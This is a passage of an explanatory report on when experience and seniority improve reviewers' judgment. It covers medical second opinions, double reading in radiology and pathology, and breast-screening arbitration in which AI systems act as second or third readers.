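The trial reviews provide separate evidence that candidates' records made almost no difference to who was chosen. The people choosing the best reviews could not see those records. Of everyone who completed a trial review, 36% had reviewed before, compared with 37% of the 52 who were chosen. About a quarter of each group had enough publications to qualify as volunteers. Screening these candidates by their CVs would have been little better than choosing at random as a way to find the good reviewers.

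### When experience teaches

Experience does improve judgment in some jobs. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, and experienced fire commanders can often tell that a building is about to collapse. The question is why years of practice in other jobs produce only confidence.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the standard source on whether experience brings better judgment. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein had long studied people whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which an expert matches something in the situation to a pattern in memory and recalls the answer. This requires an environment with regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what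 happens next, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

A sick infant shows signs that a nurse can learn to recognize, and she finds out within a day or two whether she was right. Long-term political forecasters have neither such signs nor quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study of such forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

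Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. An early twentieth-century physician was known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. More years on that ward would have made him more confident in his hunches and more dangerous to his patients. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

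Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar view by asking why researchers disagreed so sharply about experts. He concluded that they had studied different jobs. Those with a low opinion of experts had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had studied fields such as physics, where the problems are stable. Kahneman and Klein report that his review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and people who select personnel.

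Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both of his lists. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable and poor at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. "Send it to someone more experienced" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because the same person may be an expert on one line of a document and confident but unskilled on the next. We can't rely on reviewers to notice the difference, because people have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a lucky guess, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

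Auditors are relevant here because checking is their profession, but *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argued that, for many accounting tasks, people are unlikely to learn enough from ordinary work to become experts.

### What a senior post still tells us

Experts do judge better than beginners where the conditions for learning hold, which is a reasonable argument for seniority. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* describes an experiment in which experts and novices worked on a complex, partly structured problem. The experts looked at fewer pieces of information but chose more revealing ones, and their judgments were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another. Many escalated cases are probably similar, too messy for a checklist but structured enough for expertise to help. In *When should I trust my gut?* (2012), intuition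 also worked better, relative to careful analysis, for people who knew the field well, which is useful when a senior reviewer has little time.

Senior posts may also go to abler people. If the clinic promotes doctors whose diagnoses turn out to be right, rank will predict accuracy even if doctors don't improve with experience. The ICML ratings partly fit this. The reviewers the organisers invited were on average more senior than the volunteers and scored slightly higher (2.11 against 2.02). But the organisers had picked some of them for above-average reviews the year before, so the difference may come from their track record rather than their seniority.

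Most organisations can't select this way because they don't know whose decisions were right. They promote people for things they can see, such as managing staff well, winning clients or staying a long time. These are good reasons to make someone a manager, but they are weak evidence that she can find errors in a draft. Once promoted, she sees fewer cases, and her knowledge of them goes out of date.

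Reviewers who were accurate in the past may not stay accurate, either. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a letter about the 2007 study, García-Doval (2007) asked whether people who write good reviews continue to do so, as editors assume when they return to a trusted reviewer. *Peer Review*, an article on the duties of reviewers, describes a 14-year study in which Callaham and McCulloch followed individual reviewers at one journal and found that most of them received lower scores over time. Because the study followed the same people, differences between generations can't explain the decline, though editors may have come to expect more. Colleagues often fail to notice when someone's performance is declining. Hospitals have relied on doctors to report themselves or one another, and neither method works reliably, according to a commentary summarised by Becker's in *‘Test everyone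 or no one’* (July 2026).

Expertise can make some judgments worse. In *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, Larson and Billeter (2017) found that experts judging competitions were more accurate than others about high-level competitors but less accurate about low-level ones. The experts also gave harsher ratings throughout. The researchers suggest that experts grow used to near-ideal performance and lose the ability to tell weaker performances apart. Judging a competition differs from checking a medical summary, but if the same effect occurs there, a distinguished reviewer who receives mostly middling drafts will reject too many sound ones.

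### Whether reviewers of AI outputs get to learn

Years of reviewing AI outputs may teach a reviewer little. Some warning signs are consistent. A dose outside the safe range is always worth a second look, and so is a program that reads a file it has no reason to read. Other faults are harder to recognise. A junior colleague who is struggling often writes a hesitant note, while an AI system can write a wrong summary as fluently as a right one. Developers also replace their models often, so a reviewer who has learned where one version tends to go wrong may have to start again with the next.

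Feedback is the bigger problem, because in a hierarchy it mostly comes from above. The junior doctor learns what the senior physician thought of her decision, and the senior physician learns what the director thought of his if the case goes that far. The director learns nothing unless a patient comes back with a melanoma, perhaps years later and perhaps to another clinic. Because the junior doctor's feedback is the senior physician's opinion, she may over time get better at predicting that opinion without getting better at assessing moles.

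A reversal can also hide the reviewer's mistakes, as the typhoid doctor's hands hid his. Suppose a physician blocks a safe renewal and prescribes something else. The patient does well, and the physician concludes that he was right to step in, though he never sees how she would have done on the old drug.

Learning is even slower when errors are rare. If one renewal in a hundred is wrong and a physician reads fifty a month, as he might in the late stages of a pilot like Doctronic's, he will see one error every two months on average. He will learn from it only if he notices it or someone tells him about it later.

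Seniority has a fair chance of bringing skill in work where reviewers quickly learn whether they were right. A senior engineer who approves a piece of AI-written code can run tests on it within minutes and see the next day whether it broke anything, although a subtle security hole may stay hidden for years. A mathematician can sometimes use a program to check every step of a proof.

Where the work itself doesn't show reviewers whether they were right, the organisation has to provide that feedback. Cases with known answers, mixed in with the rest, can teach reviewers as well as test them, provided that someone promptly tells them which ones they got wrong. Senior reviewers need this feedback as much as beginners do, and are probably less used to it. ICML's trial reviews suggest an easy way to choose reviewers for the higher tier, which is to give every candidate the same few cases and hide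 their CVs from whoever marks the answers.

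## Second opinions in medicine

Doctors who want a second opinion on a scan or a biopsy usually look for someone who reads that kind of scan or biopsy all the time, rather than someone of higher rank. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* (Lysack, Hoy and colleagues, 2013) describes a cancer centre in Calgary where a neuroradiologist with expertise in head and neck scans re-read those that patients brought from other hospitals. He had finished his specialist training only three years earlier, so some of the radiologists whose reports he changed had probably been in practice for much longer.

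A second opinion often involves more than a new reader. In *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients*, specialist radiologists and pathologists at a South Carolina centre reviewed every patient's scans and slides. Some patients also had further imaging, and surgeons, oncologists and others discussed each case at a weekly meeting. A change in diagnosis could therefore result from the specialists' review, the new images or the discussion.

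Time also helps. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients in a Swiss hospital. Judged against the discharge diagnosis, the emergency diagnosis was wrong or incomplete in 10.1% of them. The ward doctors had days instead of hours, so they could wait for slow tests, call the family doctor and see whether the treatment worked. The researchers therefore did not count a change against the emergency doctors if nobody could reasonably have made the later diagnosis at the time. They also warned that the discharge diagnosis may itself be wrong. The odds of a discrepancy were about 70% lower when a specialist had been involved in the emergency department, but specialists were not assigned at random, so other differences between the cases may explain this.

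### Reading the same scan twice

Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies in which a second radiologist read the same images as the first. They excluded studies of breast screening and of checks on trainees. Between 0.4% and 22% of reports had a significant discrepancy, depending on the study. The reviewers did not try to pool the results because the studies defined "significant" too differently.

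Second readers who were as specialised as the first tended to change little. In one department, neuroradiologists who re-read 1,000 of one another's cases found clinically significant discrepancies in 2%. Where researchers could measure accuracy, a second reader generally found more disease but also raised more false alarms. On breast MRI, for example, sensitivity rose from 80% to 91% while specificity fell from 88% to 81%. In Murphy and colleagues' study of colon CT scans from 186 patients, double reading raised the number of cancers detected from 11 to 12 and false positives from 5 to 10. That is a loss by the net-gain condition, although most patients would accept several false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

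Sub-specialists changed more reports. They found important differences in 7.7% of 4,534 brain and spine examinations in one study that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, and major disagreements in 22% of 773 children's examinations in another. But when neuroradiologists re-read 1,081 emergency head scans, they found only four clinically significant errors.

A later meta-analysis by Andrew Rosenkrantz and colleagues covered 12,676 second readings. Yee (2018), in *Second image interpretations change patient management*, reports that 32.2% of them differed from the first reading and that 18.6% changed the patient's care. A change in care is not always an improvement. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study of 209 patients in which second opinions on breast ultrasound altered care for 33% and led to the discovery of another cancer in 5%. The remaining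 changes may have prevented some biopsies and led to other, unnecessary ones.

Unlike most such studies, the Calgary study compares some of the readings with what surgeons later removed. It covered 94 patients. Three doctors worked out from each report how large the tumour was and whether it had reached the lymph nodes, which together determine the stage of the cancer. The neuroradiologist's reports changed the stage in 53 cases (56%), and in 48 of those the new stage was more advanced.

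A head and neck surgeon then said what treatment he would recommend based on each report. His answer changed for 36 patients (38%), but for 28 of these he had answered "don't know" after the first report and chose surgery or radiotherapy after the second. He switched from surgery to radiotherapy for only one patient, and never from radiotherapy to surgery. So the second opinion mostly helped him decide on a treatment rather than change one he had already chosen.

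Pathology could confirm the stage only for the 30 patients who had surgery. The first report gave the right stage for 12 of them (40%) and the second report for 28 (93%). Part of the difference came from what the first reports left out. Fourteen of the 30 first reports didn't contain enough information to establish the extent of the main tumour, compared with three of the second reports. Some of the original radiologists may have seen the tumour clearly but not known what a head and neck surgeon needed the report to include.

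A report can also give the right stage while misjudging the spread to the lymph nodes. The neuroradiologist put the nodes in the right category only 70% of the time, against 57% for the first reports. In two patients with cancer of the larynx, the first report had described both tumour and nodes correctly, and he overstated the spread to the nodes. Both patients had stage IV cancer on either reading, so his reports still count as correct in the 93% figure. The graders could also tell from a report's style whether it was a second opinion, and Lysack and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may have read those reports more generously.

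### Rare tumours and ordinary biopsies

Sarcomas, cancers of soft tissue and bone, make up about 1% of adult cancers, so a general pathologist sees too few to become good at recognising them. *Diagnostic Differences in Expert Second-Opinion Consultation Cases at a Tertiary Sarcoma Center* (Rupani, Hallin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 581 cases that other pathologists sent to the Royal Marsden Hospital in London in a single year. The hospital's specialists changed the diagnosis in 38%, and in 25% the difference was large enough to alter treatment.

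The specialists had better tests as well as more practice, and they ran molecular tests in 190 of the cases. In one, a mutation helped to show that what the referring pathologist had diagnosed as a harmless smooth-muscle tumour was a gastrointestinal stromal tumour, which can be malignant. Still, most of the diagnoses that the specialists overturned were changed because of how the tissue looked under the microscope, which the referring pathologists could also have seen.

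Other centres report different rates. Arbiser and colleagues disagreed with 32% of the diagnoses sent to them and Lehnhardt and colleagues with 38%, while Perrier and colleagues in France disagreed with only 14%. The rates also depend on how each study counts disagreements. When a referring pathologist offered several possible diagnoses, Rupani and colleagues compared only the favoured one with the specialists' answer. They would therefore count a pathologist as wrong if she listed the right diagnosis second and asked for help because she wasn't sure.

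Comparing two reports on a referred case can't separate the specialist's skill from the benefit of having any second reader. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used a simulation to separate the two. They had 115 pathologists read sets of 60 breast biopsies, one slide per case, without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. They then combined the answers into every possible group of three readers, more than five million in all. If the first two readers agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the simulation added the third reader's diagnosis and took the majority, or the middle diagnosis if all three differed. The answer key was the consensus of three experienced breast pathologists.

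A single pathologist was wrong 24.7% of the time, and a second opinion on every case reduced this to 18.1%. The second and third readers came from the same pool as the first, so they were no better on average. The improvement came from combining independent judgments.

Practice also helped. Working alone, pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week were wrong 21.5% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the rest. When all the readers of a biopsy came from the busier group, the error rate fell to 14.3%. Consulting equally busy colleagues therefore reduced a busy pathologist's error rate by about seven percentage points, while the gap between busy and less busy pathologists working alone was about five points.

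The choice of cases for a second opinion made almost as much difference as the choice of reader. Most American pathology laboratories that have a policy on second opinions require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Pathologists working alone already got 96% of the invasive cancers right, so in the simulation this rule lowered the overall error rate only to 23.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Getting a second opinion whenever the first reader wanted one or a policy required it lowered the rate to 19.2%. The hardest category was atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer. Single readers got 52% of these cases wrong, and no strategy brought that below 34%.

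In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise with moles and melanomas, comparing general pathologists with dermatopathologists, who have extra training in skin disease.

| First reader | Second reader | Third reader, if the first two disagree | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pathologist | None | None | 52.8% |
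| General pathologist | General pathologist | General pathologist | 50.1% |
| General pathologist | General pathologist | Dermatopathologist | 46.0% |
| General pathologist | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 40.7% |
| Dermatopathologist | None | None | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 36.7% |

Adding more general pathologists hardly helped here. It halved the share of lesions that the group rated too severely, from 6.1% to 2.9%, but the share rated too mildly stayed at about 47%. A vote can cancel mistakes that only one reader makes, but to correct a mistake that most of the readers make, the group needed someone with different training.

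The dermatopathologists were less senior than the general pathologists. They were about seven years younger on average, and only 12% had read such lesions for 20 years or more, compared with 42%. But these lesions made up at least a quarter of the caseload for 43% of the dermatopathologists and for fewer than 4% of the general pathologists.

In both simulations, the readers worked independently and none could overrule the others. A hospital consultant usually knows the first diagnosis, and Elmore's later experiment with dermatopathologists showed that knowing it can make a reader much more likely to agree with it. Real second opinions may therefore correct fewer errors than simulated ones.

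### Surgeons who disagree about backs

A pathologist can sometimes settle an argument between radiologists. Nobody has an equivalent way of settling one between spinal surgeons. Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues (2022), in *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, found 12 studies, none of them a randomised trial and 11 of them of poor quality. The first and second opinions agreed on the need for surgery in as few as 0% of cases and as many as 83%. (The 0% comes from a hospital board that reviewed only 11 patients.)

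The best of the studies, by Lenza and colleagues, followed 425 people in Brazil whose doctors had recommended spinal surgery. Two doctors who were not spine surgeons saw each patient, and the case went to a board of surgeons unless both advised against an operation. The second opinion matched the original diagnosis for 53% of patients. It supported surgery for 34% of patients, and the operation first recommended for 16%.

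Some of the operations may well have been unnecessary, but we can't conclude that most were. That depends on whether each patient would do better with the operation than without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person. A year later, patients whom the service had advised against surgery reported about as much pain and disability as those who had been operated on. But more than 70% of the participants didn't report this information, and the two groups had different problems to begin with. None of the 12 studies compared the health of patients who got a second opinion with that of patients who didn't.

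The evidence from surgery rates is also inconclusive. When one American insurer required patients to see a rehabilitation physician before a surgeon, operations fell by 29%. At another insurer with a similar requirement, operations fell temporarily, but five years after the requirement began, the rate was 9% higher than before. The requirement there may only have delayed some patients' operations.

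Even a lasting fall in surgery wouldn't show that the second doctor had better judgment. Ferreira and colleagues point out that spinal fusion, the operation that second opinions most often rejected, has doubtful benefits for patients whose pain comes from wear and tear. If most of those patients would do as well without it, a doctor who advised every patient against it would be right most of the time, without being able to tell which patients needed it. That advice might still be good for patients, but a rule against the operation could achieve the same result more cheaply than a second consultation.

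### From disagreement to improvement

Disagreement rates can mislead in radiology and pathology too, partly because referred cases are unusual. The Royal Marsden's 38% comes from tumours that were sent there because someone found them puzzling. When the hospital routinely re-read the slides of patients transferring there for treatment, it changed 27% to 28% of the diagnoses, and 11% to 16% in ways that mattered for treatment. Lysack and colleagues put the discrepancy rate in general radiology practice at only about 3%. An organisation that copied the sarcoma centre's arrangement for routine work would find far fewer errors to correct than the centre does.

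Hard cases probably don't explain the whole difference, though. The neuroradiologists who disagreed about only 2% of one another's cases were working in a department where 92% of the scans showed disease. A caseload full of illness doesn't by itself make specialists disagree. (They did all work in the same place, and may have shared some of the same mistakes.)

Studies also often judge the first reader by whether the specialist agrees. Geijer and Geijer warn of this in studies of sub-specialist readers, and the disability judges were similarly judged against the Appeals Council. The simulations avoid the crudest form of this problem because separate panels supplied the correct answers. But the skin panel consisted of three experts who also helped to write the paper, and dermatopathologists may have agreed with them partly because they had learned the same conventions. Piepkorn and colleagues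 note that the features pathologists use to grade moles vary continuously, with no objective point at which one category ends and the next begins. A diagnosis of a borderline mole may therefore be marked wrong only because the pathologist drew the line in a different place from the panel.

Later confirmation avoids this problem, but only some patients have it, and they are not a random sample. Surgeons usually remove cancers of the mouth, while the Calgary centre usually treats cancers of the upper throat with radiotherapy. Mouth cancers were therefore 63% of the confirmed cases but only 26% of all the cases. The 93% is weak evidence about cancers of the upper throat, because only two of them reached a pathologist.

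The second opinion can affect which patients get a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a specialist disagrees with the first report on 100 patients. She judges that 50 have cancers a surgeon can remove, and surgery confirms that she is right about 45. She judges that the cancer has spread too far in the other 50, so nobody operates, and she is right about only 25. A study that counted only confirmed diagnoses would report that she was right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%.

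*Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology* (Alves and Cunha, 2018) compared first and second readings of 153 MRI scans of women with suspected cancer of the womb lining at a cancer centre in Lisbon. The study excluded patients with new scans or tissue samples, so the specialists worked from the same images as the first readers. The two readings disagreed in 58 cases. Later examination of tissue settled 41 of these. The specialist was more accurate in 31 and the first reader in ten. The other 17 patients had died, declined surgery or gone elsewhere.

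Alves and Cunha report confirmation only for the disagreements, so we can't tell how many errors both readers missed and can't calculate the specialists' correct-reversal rate. We can still judge whether the specialists did more good than harm, because that depends only on whether more than half of their changes were right. In Lisbon, even if the first reader had been right in all 17 unconfirmed cases, the specialists would have been right in 31 of 58, or 53%.

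The Calgary figures can't pass such a strict test, because pathology checked only 17 of the 53 changes of stage. But it supported 16 of those 17, and Yee reports that in Rosenkrantz's meta-analysis the second reading was the accurate one in 90.5% of the examinations where the two readings differed. The unconfirmed cases would have to be very different from the confirmed ones for second readings to have reduced accuracy overall.

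Pathologists can also be wrong, as the breast simulation shows, and some of the Lisbon tumours may have grown between the scan and the operation. Still, there is good evidence that specialists improve on generalists' readings of difficult cases in their own field, sometimes without new tests. The evidence is much weaker for routine cases, and it does not support sending a case to someone who merely has a higher rank.

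It may make more sense for the specialist to read first. In the skin simulation, one dermatopathologist working alone did as well as a general pathologist backed by two dermatopathologists. Double reading also takes a lot of time. Norwegian radiologists were double-reading about a third of all examinations, which took up an estimated 20% to 25% of their departments' working hours. Geijer and Geijer suggest that having sub-specialists read the scans in the first place may be more efficient. Since digital images are easy to send, they propose joining small hospitals into one large virtual department, where every radiologist could specialise.

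## Arbitration in breast screening, with human and AI readers

Studies of second opinions usually confirm the diagnosis only for patients who go on to have surgery or a biopsy. Breast screening programmes invite women back every two or three years, so researchers can also find out what happened to the women whom reviewers did not call in for tests. Many programmes have a formal higher tier of review, called arbitration, for cases in which two readers disagree.

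### How double reading works

A reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, examines a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Most women who are recalled turn out not to have cancer. A second reader then examines the same images and also decides whether to recall her. If neither reader wants a recall, the woman gets a normal result, and nobody has a reason to look at the images again until she returns or develops a symptom. If only one reader wants a recall, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. If both want a recall, some centres recall the woman without arbitration, while others send her case to arbitration too, to avoid needless tests.

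*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that for every 1,000 women screened in Norway in 2024, radiologists discussed 72 at a consensus meeting, which is Norway's form of arbitration. They recalled 32 and found cancer in about six.

Arbitration can take women off the recall list but can't add anyone, because only women flagged by at least one reader go to arbitration. It is therefore meant to raise specificity while losing as little sensitivity as possible.

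Screen-detected cancers are found by tests after a recall. Interval cancers are found after a normal result but before the next screening, usually because the woman notices a symptom. Next-round cancers are found at the next screening. Interval and next-round cancers make this ground truth unusually good because they can reveal mistakes about women whom every reviewer cleared.

A later cancer doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because it may have been too small to see at screening or not yet there. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers in a Swiss programme. Radiologists found no abnormality on the earlier images in 68.9% of them and classed the other 31.1% as potentially missed. The second figure depends heavily on how much the radiologists know when they look back, since a shadow is easier to find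 if they have been told where the tumour was.

### Replacing the second reader with an AI system

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used this kind of follow-up to test how arbitration affects an AI system's findings. They started with the records of 50,000 women from two National Health Service centres in London. After exclusions, mostly of images that the AI system could not process, 45,602 women remained, of whom 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

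The study compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used the decisions that two human readers had made at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with a Google system, which recommends for or against a recall and draws boxes around suspicious areas. The researchers then applied each centre's rule for arbitration. Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, while Centre 2 arbitrates every case in which either reader recommends a recall.

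This produced 8,732 cases to arbitrate, which 22 qualified readers worked through in pairs. Each pair saw the new images, any from the previous screening, and the earlier readers' decisions, including the system's boxes in the AI arm. The pair then agreed on a decision, which did not affect any patient's care.

In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

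| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity (44,879 women without cancer) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

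The overall sensitivities look low because the study also counts cancers that were found only later, up to three years after screening. The 100% figure is true by definition, since a cancer could be screen-detected only if one of the original readers had flagged it.

After arbitration, the two arms performed almost the same. The AI arm met the study's test for being no worse than the human arm, and its slightly higher sensitivity could be due to chance. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, and the human arm had flagged 51. Arbitration left 31 of them flagged in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm, which reduced the AI arm's lead from 73 cancers to ten.

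Arbitration by the pairs worked as intended. In the AI arm, the pairs removed roughly 3,900 false alarms and missed 117 cancers, or about 33 false alarms removed for each cancer missed. In the human arm, they removed about 2,300 false alarms and missed 56 cancers, a ratio of about 42 to one. Both results are large improvements by the net-gain condition, though a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm.

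The centres' different rules affected the workload much more than the result. In the human arm, arbitration raised specificity from 93.6% to 96.4% at Centre 1 and from 88.8% to 96.6% at Centre 2. Using the AI system raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158 at Centre 1 and from 2,558 to 3,125 at Centre 2. It still saved an estimated 36% and 44% of total reading time by reducing the work of the first tier, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

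A companion study shows that judging an AI reader without the arbitration that follows can be misleading. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same system on 115,973 women at five services. They calculated that, before arbitration, using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. When Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate, the two arms detected 7.8 and 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference too small to rule out chance.

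### The 93 dismissed cancers

Of the 117 cancers lost in the AI arm, the AI system had recalled 93, and only the first human reader had recalled the other 24. Xi and Golden (2026) are too harsh on the panels when they write, in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the system on all 93.

Thirteen of the 93 were screen-detected cancers, which are the clearest mistakes because the programme had recalled the same women from the same images and found the cancer. The other 80 were 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers, and the original readers or arbiters had not recalled those women either.

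Specialists who took no part in the arbitration had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, so Warren and colleagues could check the system's boxes against those locations.

| What the AI system had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
| One cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| The wrong place | 36 |

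In 36 cases, or 43%, the system had therefore recommended recalling a woman who did have cancer, but had marked something other than the cancer. For example, it might draw a box around a harmless calcium deposit in the left breast, and a tumour might later appear in the right one. The recall would count as correct in the study, but arbiters who judged the deposit harmless would have been right about it. A recall might have led to the tumour by luck, if the further tests had covered both breasts.

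The published figures allow a rough check of how well the pairs could tell the AI system's correct recalls from its incorrect ones. The system recalled about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs dismissed 80 of these, or about three-quarters. They also dismissed about three-quarters of its recalls of women without cancer (2,307 of 3,124). So on cancers that were not found at the original screening, the pairs did no better than if they had dismissed three-quarters of the system's recalls at random. They did very well on screen-detected cancers, dismissing only 13 of the roughly 330 that the system had recalled, but human readers had already found those cancers.

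Earlier images probably explain some of the dismissals. Three-quarters of the 93 women had a previous mammogram available, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI system does not use earlier images, so the arbiters had relevant evidence that it lacked. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, though this comparison can mislead if a cancer grows slowly. However, the arbiters reported that earlier images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the dismissed cancer cases that had them, only slightly more than the 60.0% for all arbitrated cases in the AI arm that had them.

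The system also gave the arbiters little help in telling its better suggestions from its worse ones, since it showed boxes but no measure of confidence. The women with dismissed cancers had an average of 1.27 boxes in wrong places, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Twelve of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards said the system marked too many calcium deposits. Across both arms, about 93% of the cases sent to arbitration involved women without cancer, so an arbiter who had come to expect false alarms was usually right.

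It is also doubtful whether a person could have seen all of these cancers, even where the box was in the right place. The specialists who recorded the locations knew where each tumour had later appeared, so a box that overlaps that area doesn't show that anything was visible there three years earlier.

But a further review can find some of the cancers that arbiters dismiss. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on a different AI system, run alongside ordinary double reading of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The system flagged 1,345 women whom the ordinary process had cleared. Panels of two or three senior readers reviewed these cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. The usual arbiters had already dismissed four of the 11.

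The senior panels could see the AI system's boxes and were told to recall women with even subtle changes. Either of these, rather than seniority, could explain the difference. The panels spent half a minute or less on 63% of the cases, and their most common reason for dismissing a case was that nothing had changed since the earlier mammogram. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 women they dismissed will develop an interval cancer.

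### Arbiters are not always senior

The arbiters in the London study were not necessarily senior to the readers they overruled. They had between 3 and 36 years of experience and were paired mainly according to who was free at the same time. Unlike the first readers, they worked together and knew that somebody had found the case suspicious.

Screening programmes differ in who arbitrates. Of the 46 English centres in one large trial, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. In Norway, the two radiologists who read the images discuss the case and bring in a third only if they can't agree, so most decisions there involve no one more senior.

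Germany comes closer to the usual idea of escalation, because a programme director joins the two readers in a meeting. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI system to this arrangement for 15,356 women. Cases sent to the meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the extra cases led to 149 more recalls and the detection of ten more cancers. But the study counted a woman as free of cancer if the meeting decided against further tests, so its reported sensitivity of 100% would almost certainly have been lower with the follow-up used in London.

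None of these studies compared senior arbiters with junior ones on the same cases, so they can't show whether greater seniority would have helped. They can only show what happens when qualified colleagues take another look.

### When the second reader can see the first decision

Most cases go to arbitration because the readers disagree, and readers disagree less when one knows what the other decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, measured this in the records of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. For women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not want a recall, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either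 way.

So second readers seem to copy some decisions to recall a woman but not, on this evidence, decisions not to recall her. This is likely to cause more false alarms rather than more missed cancers. If a centre arbitrates only disagreements, a copied recall also skips arbitration, because the two readers appear to agree.

The outcomes fit this explanation. Where the second reader was blinded, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% elsewhere. Specificity was slightly higher (96.89% against 96.68%), and sensitivity was about the same. But the centres had chosen whether to blind their second readers. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, so some of the difference probably comes from the centres themselves.

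Cooper and colleagues also describe Dutch research led by Klompenhouwer, in a programme that recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. Blinding the second reader raised sensitivity from 75.5% to 83.1%, and recalls from 2.9% to 3.3% of women. The researchers later asked a third reader to settle the disagreements retrospectively. With this arbitration, sensitivity would have been 76% with blinding and 72.7% without it, so the gain from blinding fell by more than half. Arbitration had a similar effect with the AI system in London. A more independent second reader finds cancers that the first one missed, and in those cases the arbiters have only one reader's judgement in favour of recall.

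Copying also depends on who read first. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) compared 81 pairs of readers across 83,265 examinations in north-east Scotland, where second readers start without seeing the first reader's decision but can choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. If agreement depended only on the two readers' skill, it would not matter which of them read first.

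Pairs of readers who agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration. The study estimated that moving from a fairly low level of agreement to a high one would reduce arbitrations by 36 per 1,000 cases. An experienced first reader can therefore keep a case from reaching arbitration without having any authority over the second reader. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it had only 11 readers and no data on interval cancers, so it could easily have missed a link.

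### When the other reader is an AI system

Second readers may be less inclined to copy an AI system. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists in Strasbourg to second-read the mammograms of 220 women. For each case, the researchers chose at random whether the first opinion came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader its source. The second reader's decision was final.

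When the first opinions were equally right or wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if the opinion came from the AI system, mainly because they cancelled its false alarms. They also corrected a first reader's error more often when told who had read first, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they were not told.

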